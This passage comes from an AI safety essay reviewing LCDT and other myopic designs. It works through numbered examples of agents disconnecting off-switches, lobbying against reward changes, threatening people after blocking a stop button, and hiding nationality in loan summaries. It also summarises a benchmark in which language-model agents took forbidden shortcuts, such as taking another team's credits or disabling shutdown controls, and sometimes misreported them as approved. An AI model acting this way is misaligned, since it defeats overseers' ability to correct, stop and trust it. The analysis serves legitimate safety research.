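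*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that act less than optimally or can't see the whole environment. This version depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

Neither result shows that agents will take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when this happens. They also acknowledge that they assume every reassignment counts equally, although designers usually try to specify a good reward.

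Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this last point. An agent pursues its own goals, so what it would do under reshuffled goals is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make the danger easy to avoid. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same must accept that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown depends on that number too.

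Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because they also care about others and about the law. This reply is fair for an agent with good values, but it is weaker if the agent ignores its influence on people. Even if an LCDT agent cares about people's welfare, it ignores any harm it causes by influencing their decisions, so those values restrain it less.

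*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. It is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### What happens to options when the future self is fixed

LCDT weakens the argument in another way, because it also cuts the arrows to the agent's own later choices. Having two options is worth 2/3 in the earlier example because the agent will later pick the better one. Under LCDT, the agent instead predicts its later pick from a fixed prior. If the prior is even, the agent expects the average of the two rewards, which is 1/2, the same as for a state with no options.

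So an LCDT agent needn't value options for their own sake. But if the prior correctly predicts that the agent will pick the better option, the value rises to 2/3 again. And if the agent settles on a whole plan in a single decision, rather than making its choices one at a time, there are no later choices to cut, and the original argument applies.

### The paperclip factory

The earlier example of laying a factory's foundations comes from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where Shimi and Hubinger use a paperclip factory to show that the prior can allow long-term plans.

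Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can either make paperclips by hand today, for a utility of 2, or lay the foundations of a factory, which lowers its utility by 1. The factory adds 10 if the agent finishes it tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If the prior gives a probability *q* that the agent will finish, laying the foundations has an expected utility of 10*q* − 1. This is 8 when *q* is 0.9, so the agent starts the factory, as it would for any *q* above 0.3.

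In the discussion of the proposal, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a prior under which the agent does nothing from tomorrow onward. This prior sets *q* to 0, so the foundations score −1 and the agent makes paperclips by hand.

Byrnes also saw a drawback. Difficult problems usually take several steps, such as gathering background knowledge and then thinking it through, and an agent that expects to do nothing after the first step has no reason to take it. An agent that expects to go on making decisions much as it does now can do this work, but it also goes back to planning for the long term.

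The two are hard to separate. Using the same numbers, suppose reading a pump's manual scores −1 today and allows a repair that scores 10 tomorrow, while a quick patch scores 2 today. Reading the manual then scores 10*q* − 1, the same as laying the foundations, so no single value of *q* allows one and prevents the other. Designers could use a prior in which the agent's future self repairs pumps but never builds factories. But they would then have to decide in advance which plans are acceptable, even though LCDT was supposed to spare them from judging harmful behaviour case by case.

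Shimi agreed with Byrnes's account and said he didn't know how to decide where the prior should come from. He accepted that this was a problem for an LCDT agent that solves problems directly. He again proposed having the agent imitate something else, such as HCH, because the agent can think through many steps while working out what HCH would do.

Shimi and Hubinger also say the factory plan requires a strong belief that the agent will continue. Plans with many steps do require this. If there are ten more steps and each has an even chance under the prior, the agent expects to finish about once in 1,000 attempts, so the factory would have to be worth more than 3,000 to justify the foundations. But a short plan with a large payoff requires much less confidence. If one more step would complete a factory worth 3,000, any *q* above 0.001 is enough.

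The agent still sees no point in starting the factory if builders would have to accept a contract. Automation weakens this protection because it replaces people with machines that may not count as agents under LCDT.

### Investing without lobbying

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) shows in a simulation how an agent can stop trying to influence people and still expand its equipment. The agent runs a car factory and at first gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people change the reward for each petrol car to −2. In each step, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay this change.

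An ordinary agent lobbied in this simulation whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman's safer design adds a compensating term to the agent's utility, like the one in the shutdown-button design that Soares and colleagues studied. This agent never lobbied. (In a second simulation, where people might also attack the factory, it did lobby when its lobbying was moderately effective. The cause was the way the compensation was calculated, and LCDT has no such term.)

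Holtman then let the agent stop production for one step to install equipment that would raise its output of petrol cars from 10 to 16 per step. When offered this just before people changed the reward, an ordinary agent with little lobbying power declined. The safer agent installed the equipment and never used it, because it planned as if its reward would never change. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that carries on with a policy until the day the policy ends.

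Ignoring its influence on people can also leave an agent with less power. In another version, the safer agent skipped maintenance on the equipment for making electric cars, and the equipment broke soon after people had asked for electric cars. Removing the incentive to influence people thus makes an agent invest for a future in which its actions don't change people's decisions, rather than making it aim to acquire less.

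### The off-switch

Shutdown involves both kinds of power, since people decide whether to press the switch and the wiring determines what happens if they do. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if people stop it first. They will press the switch with probability 0.3. The agent can persuade them that all is well, which lowers this probability to 0.05 but reduces its reward by 0.02. It can also disconnect the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.05. People would notice this and, with probability 0.9, cut off the building's electricity instead. The LCDT agent's prior is that it will leave the switch alone.

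| Action | Score on an accurate model | Score under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Persuade people not to press | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Disconnect the switch | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An ordinary agent persuades people. The LCDT agent treats the 0.3 as fixed, so persuasion only costs it 0.02. Disconnecting the switch saves the full 0.3, because a press would then do nothing, and the agent ignores the power cut that it would provoke. As with the rewired buttons, LCDT protects the person's decision but not its effect. (An even prior between carrying on and disconnecting lowers their scores to 0.40 and 0.50, but the agent still disconnects the switch.)

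Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the same distinction formally, using separate variables for the human's request and for whether the system actually shuts down. They note that the older indifference methods remove the incentive to influence the request but don't necessarily give the agent a reason to preserve equipment it uses only for shutdown.

Part of the remedy is to change what the agent values. Suppose stopping after a press is worth 0.5, while carrying on after one is worth nothing. Under LCDT, leaving the switch connected now scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and disconnecting it scores 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, and it still has no reason to persuade anyone. An ordinary agent with the same values would persuade people, for a score of about 0.96, because it prefers finishing to stopping. The cut therefore helps here, but only once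 the designers have given the agent a reason to stop when people ask.

Carey and Everitt describe a similar method, causal indifference, as a kind of path-specific objective. It gives an agent a reason to be ready for a shutdown request but no reason to keep people properly informed. Their standard for a controllable agent requires both. The agent must obey shutdown requests, people must always be able to stop it without suffering a loss, and it must make sure they ask for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions won't leave people worse off on average. An agent that ignores its influence on people may meet the last condition by luck, but it can't aim to, because that would mean trying to influence their decisions.

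### Whether open power-seeking is easier to stop

Hubinger's argument that an LCDT agent's faults show early applies to power-seeking too. An ordinary agent that wanted more computers might behave well for months, until nobody could stop it. An LCDT agent has no reason to wait or placate anyone, so it may start taking computers while it controls only a few and its developers have a better chance of stopping it.

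This advantage is limited because the agent ignores only the resistance it provokes and still plans for resistance it already expects. In the off-switch example, it disconnects the switch because it expects a 0.3 chance of a press, and it might lock the room or keep a spare generator for the same reason. These precautions affect only objects, not people, so the cut doesn't discourage them, and they could make the agent harder to stop after people have caught it.

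Easier detection helps only if someone is monitoring the agent and has time to act. Developers can meter electricity and computing time, so large acquisitions of either are fairly easy to notice. A single quick step, such as disconnecting a switch, leaves them less time to respond, and it still takes effect even though the agent predicts people's reactions poorly.

### How often language models take forbidden shortcuts

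Direct evidence about blind agents is lacking, but the benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) measured how often ordinary language-model agents take useful steps that their instructions forbid. It gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval or disabling the controls that were about to shut down a machine. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The benchmark judged behaviour mainly by what the agent had changed on the system, not by its explanations.

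The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two versions permitted the shortcut, so some of these runs broke no rule. The published differences between versions imply that 54 of the 86 runs came from the five versions that clearly forbade it, where the rate was also 5.1 per cent.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
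| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Models rarely took a permitted shortcut that achieved nothing, and they took the forbidden one most often when they couldn't finish the task without it. Telling them that success was critical had no effect on the total. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

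Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In most cases the model had tried the official procedure first. The tasks were short simulations without real users, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

None of these agents was blind to its influence on people, so the benchmark can't show how often an LCDT agent would take such shortcuts. It does suggest that models take a shortcut partly because it is useful, and a shortcut that works through software or equipment is just as useful to an LCDT agent. Some models also misreported what they had done, in one case describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. An LCDT agent would have no motive to mislead a reader in this way.

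Letting an agent report that it is blocked might work less well as a safeguard if the agent is blind. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in 4 of 18 when the models could file a report that they were blocked and the report counted as completing the task. An LCDT agent would value filing the report if a program gave the credit automatically, but would see nothing to gain if a manager had to read the report and decide whether to accept it.

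## What is lost when every route is closed

Each fix for the loopholes that let a blind agent manipulate people makes the agent ignore more of the effects of its actions. Critics of LCDT conclude that an agent made safe in this way could do almost nothing useful. LCDT's defenders partly agree, and propose using it for only one kind of job.

### Work that depends on approval

Besides being unable to ask a human to open a door, an LCDT agent is indifferent to whether a human approves of its work. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, using two versions of a problem in which the agent should choose the action its overseer wants. In one, a human grades the agent's choice, giving it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the other, a simple calculation does the grading. The LCDT agent chooses correctly when the calculation grades it. When the human does, LCDT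 cuts the arrow from the agent's choice to the human's decision, so both actions score the same and the agent has no reason to choose the right one, even if it knows exactly which action the human wants.

Holtman considered what this means for reinforcement learning. If a person provides the reward, random behaviour scores as well as any other in the LCDT agent's altered model, so the agent is useless as an economic tool. If the reward comes from a sensor, or from software that nobody has labelled an agent, he thought LCDT might perform very well and would also suppress the incentive to manipulate bystanders. So a blind agent could plausibly run a furnace using its thermometer, but it couldn't learn to write reports that a reader finds helpful.

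Designers might get around this by training a program on people's past ratings and having it grade the agent. The agent would then try to get high scores from the program, including by finding answers that the program overrates. If the program copied the raters well enough, Collman's argument that an accurate simulation of a person is also an agent would apply to it. The program would then need a label, which would bring the indifference back.

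### The burned kite

Collman's kite example raises a different problem, whether a blind agent can make sensible predictions at all. The agent can either remark on the weather or burn a kite that somebody is flying. The owner can steer the kite left, steer it right or gesture angrily, but if the kite has been burned, the owner can only gesture. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 0.1 to burning the kite. If the owner is equally likely to choose each available action, the probabilities are as follows.

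| Agent's action and model | Steers left | Steers right | Gesticulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks on the weather, accurate model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Burns the kite, accurate model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either action, LCDT | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

An LCDT agent that considers burning the kite therefore expects the owner to steer it afterwards with probability 0.6. Collman saw only two explanations for this. The agent could believe that burning does nothing, so the kite is still there to steer. Or it could hold inconsistent beliefs, such as being 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent certain that its owner is still flying it.

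Collman accepted that an agent can coherently assume that people ignore its actions when they choose among their options, since this requires only a strange belief about how they think, but not that they have options they lack. Nearly every action with consequences changes, at least slightly, what somebody will be able to do later. So Collman concluded that, in any plausible model of the world, an agent that influences no other agents influences nothing.

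This isn't fatal to LCDT, because LCDT doesn't require the agent to make its beliefs consistent. The agent works forward from its action along the remaining arrows. It never reasons backward from the owner's steering to the existence of a kite, so it doesn't conclude that its actions are futile. LCDT uses Collman's second option, and the agent plans with inconsistent beliefs. Hubinger accepted this and asked what bad things such an agent would do.

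One problem is that the agent's choices can depend on an arbitrary detail of the graph. Collman noticed that a graph could make the kite's existence depend either on whether its owner can fly it or on whether the agent has burned it. In reality the two conditions are equivalent, but after the cut, the kite survives the fire in the first graph and not in the second.

Suppose that flying the kite keeps birds off a field, which is worth 1 to the agent, and burning it gives off heat worth 0.2. On an accurate model, leaving the kite alone scores 0.67 and burning it scores 0.2. Under LCDT, leaving it alone scores 0.6. If the graph shows the birds reacting to the owner's steering, burning the kite scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the agent burns it. If the birds react only when there is both a kite and somebody steering it, burning scores 0.2, and the agent leaves it alone. The two graphs make identical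 predictions before the cut, so designers wouldn't find the difference by testing those predictions.

Holtman's view lies between Collman's and Hubinger's. He thought the model would still produce scores, but possibly bad ones, particularly if it was learned, because the cut can give it combinations far outside its training data. For example, no data show how birds respond to a man steering a kite that doesn't exist. Still, he treated coherence as a matter of degree and thought the right kind of error could suppress a dangerous incentive while leaving the agent fairly good at its job. The field example supports him, since one of the two incoherent graphs gives the right choice.

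### Routing effects through people's options

Collman's repair routes an action's effects through a new node that represents what other people can do. LCDT treats this node as part of an agent. In the kite example, the agent's belief about whether the owner has a kite to fly now comes from the prior. The agent expects the kite to survive with probability 0.9 even if it sets the kite on fire, and it expects the owner to behave accordingly. Its beliefs are consistent again because it has taken Collman's first option and believes that burning the kite probably does nothing.

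The repair affects useful actions too. In the original door example, the LCDT agent could at least push the door. But an open door changes what people can do, because they can walk through it, so the repair sends that effect through the new node. With an even prior, the agent expects the door to open with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77 whether it pushes or asks, so it no longer has a reason to do either, as Collman feared.

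The repair doesn't make the agent careful either, as Collman acknowledged. If the heat from the burning kite reaches the agent's utility without passing through the new node, the agent will burn the kite for the 0.2 while expecting it to survive.

### Retreating to imitation

Collman asked for an example in which an LCDT agent changes what a person can do and still draws coherent conclusions. Shimi replied that there isn't one. He thought the real disagreement was about whether an agent has to handle such cases to be valuable. He and Hubinger believed that it doesn't, because it can imitate a trusted process instead of acting in the world on its own account.

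The process they had in mind is HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult simulated copies of themselves. For example, a person deciding whether a town should build a bridge might ask one copy about the soil and another about the traffic, then combine their answers. The number of copies has no fixed limit, so nobody can run the full process, and the agent has to predict what it would produce.

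An LCDT agent does as well as an ordinary agent in the simplest form of this job. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, a human takes one action with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, and the agent earns 1 for matching the human's action. The human's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, so LCDT has no arrow to cut. Both kinds of agent pick the likelier action and score 0.75 on average.

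LCDT also prevents an agent from cheating by editing its internal model of HCH. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory would make the simulated people always give the same answer, because that answer would be easy to match. LCDT cuts the arrow from the edit to the simulated people's decisions, so the agent sees no benefit in making the edit. Hubinger claimed that LCDT therefore lets an agent work hard at simulating something efficiently without corrupting it, and that no other known decision theory does this.

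### Whether the danger moves into the simulation

Collman objected that imitation mostly moves the problem of deception into the simulation. He couldn't see why finding a simulation that doesn't deceive would be easier than finding an agent that doesn't.

Shimi and Hubinger expected some gain in safety even if the simulated system is deceptive, because the agent has to model that system explicitly and people could study the model. Collman answered that the agent only has to run the simulation, not understand it. Its graph might contain a single opaque box that takes in a question and outputs HCH's answer. Shimi thought that a competitive agent would have to break the simulated person down further, which would at least show which variables belong to the person. But LCDT can lose track of the person's label when the person is broken into parts such as perception, memory and movement, so it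 may protect less in a more readable model.

Holtman was concerned about errors, because a model of a person is never perfect and HCH uses it over and over. Suppose each person consults two copies, down to five levels below the first person. That makes 63 people. If each of them makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer, the answer is right only 53 per cent of the time. Collman was less worried about this, provided that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate, because the final answer would then come with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

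His more serious objection was that an efficient simulation of people would probably contain agents, which an LCDT agent reasons about badly. Suppose the simulated people answer correctly 70 per cent of the time. The agent could spend 0.01 on a better memory for them, raising this to 95 per cent, or save 0.01 with a cheaper memory that lowers it to 20 per cent. If the graph labels the simulated people as agents, the LCDT agent assumes its choice of memory won't affect their answers, so it takes the cheaper one. If the graph doesn't label them as agents, it can choose the memory sensibly, but it regains the incentive to rewrite its model of HCH.

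Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent would need to know how to divide its own decision into smaller computations and which of them to label. Hubinger hoped that newer mathematical tools would help, since every theory based on causal decision theory has some version of the problem. Simulating HCH without any internal agents would avoid the problem, but might be inefficient. So the defence works for imitation as a task, but it doesn't show that an LCDT agent could do it well. Collman later wrote that LCDT removes the incentives it targets, but that he expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

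### Blinding the agent to one thing at a time

Other designs cut fewer links and choose them more carefully. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent with an input terminal that people can use to replace its reward function when they find a fault in it. The aim is to keep the terminal working while removing the agent's incentive to control it.

Suppose the current reward function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the first step to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 in every later step. If its model is accurate, it enters the new function. Holtman adds that it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

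The safer version plans with a model in which the present reward function scores all future steps, whatever the terminal later receives. In this model, entering the new function earns 0 in the first step instead of 10 and changes nothing afterwards, so the agent makes paperclips. The terminal still works in the real world, and people can redirect the agent whenever they like. This agent behaves like the one in Holtman's earlier car factory, which never lobbied against a change to its reward.

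The design leaves the agent's other links to people unchanged. The agent can ask somebody to open a door, and it can predict that a man whose kite has burned will stop steering it. Its planning model differs from reality only in the software that runs inside the agent. Holtman considers this model more plausible than the worlds LCDT produces, where people's behaviour can contradict the physical facts.

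The drawback is that the agent can still manipulate or coerce people for other reasons. In Holtman's example, the stop button does nothing in the agent's planning model, so the agent has no direct reason to guard it. But the agent might consider threatening to kill people unless they help make paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threat works better once they can't reach the button, so it may block the button first. Holtman advises watching for this move and pressing the button in time. If the agent predicts that people would always press the button in time, it has no reason to try to block it.

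Holtman also gives a general recipe in which designers list the things the agent should be indifferent to, find every path that runs through them to the agent's utility, and delete or redirect those paths. At the extreme, they could delete the utility itself, which would make the agent indifferent to everything and useless. How useful the agent remains depends on how long the list is. LCDT's list contains every decision by anybody, while the terminal design's has one item.

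### Keeping the overseer's approval

MONA, the short-sighted training method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, rewards an agent partly for an overseer's approval. This keeps the link between the agent's actions and the overseer's judgment, which is the link LCDT agents are most limited by losing. A MONA agent could therefore learn to ask somebody to open a door if the overseer expects that to help, but it could also learn to mislead the overseer.

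In the loan task, MONA gave up only the part of the score that came from cheating. Ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions by covertly including nationality in the rewritten application, while MONA reached about 70 per cent, the best possible without nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's didn't change.

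The researchers made a finer comparison in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised (MONA is the one-step case) and how much random noise they added to the approval.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the job as intended, and agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, an agent had to look further ahead to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, agents could perform well without cheating if they looked the right number of steps ahead, but designers would have to find that number. That is harder outside a grid world because designers may not recognise the cheating.

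Heath's agent with learned approval had the worst result for usefulness, seldom doing the intended task. But it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and its overseer was trained on only 512 examples. Longer training might restore most of the lost usefulness, or it might bring the cheating back.

MONA also has a drawback that these tasks couldn't reveal. An agent trained with it learns plans whose value the overseer can see in advance, so it would be unlikely to find a strategy like AlphaGo's famous move. It could still outdo people through speed and scale, or by explaining a new idea well enough to win approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed this drawback for strongly superhuman systems, but in early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then.

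How much the agent loses depends on how the overseer forms an opinion. The safest method is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive method is to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the job. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect a high reward and bid up the approval. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the plan run in the real world and grades the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

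MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw the model write code that listed the expected answer to each test. They penalised long programs, which removed the advantage of this trick. In general, the overseer has to keep the steps small enough to judge.

A commenter asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. One reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would waste some clicks and still book the table. This seems right for tasks where mistakes show up quickly, and an LCDT agent with a human judge could not do as well.

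### Long forecasts from short-sighted models

Some forecasts can't be checked for months, and a model that cares only about its next grade has little reason to think hard about them. In *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026), Arun proposes breaking one long forecast into a chain of short ones. To forecast an election on 7 November, developers ask the model on 7 August what it will say on 7 September about what it will say on 7 October. They grade each forecast against the next one, and the October forecast against the result. No grade takes longer than about a month. In theory, the model's best strategy at every step is to forecast the election honestly, because if it could foresee its later self's mistake, it should expect its later self to avoid it.

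Small biases can add up along the chain. If the model adds 2 points of bias towards one candidate at each step, and predicts that its later self will do the same, the August forecast is off by 6 points. Training should reduce this, since developers can measure the error from each biased step. Developers also have to keep control of the grading until the last step.

Publishing a forecast may change the outcome. Arun mentions LCDT models as a possible remedy but says that they have problems too and would need some modification. One problem is the approval problem again, because a program, not a person, would have to decide the grades. Another is the prior. In the earlier profits example, a company with a basic profit of 6 earns 4.2 + 0.6*f* when the published forecast is *f*. An LCDT forecaster predicts people's reaction from its prior over its own forecast. If the prior puts the forecast at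 6, the forecaster publishes 7.8, and the company then earns 8.88. If the prior correctly predicts what the forecaster will publish, the forecast is 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling one. The forecast is therefore wrong unless the prior is accurate, and an accurate prior brings back the problem that the cut was supposed to solve.

LCDT does better in the earlier bank example, where an ordinary forecaster has a reason to announce a collapse. An LCDT forecaster has no such reason and announces whichever outcome its prior leads it to expect. Designers could choose a prior that favours the bank's survival, provided they know about the danger before anyone asks the question.
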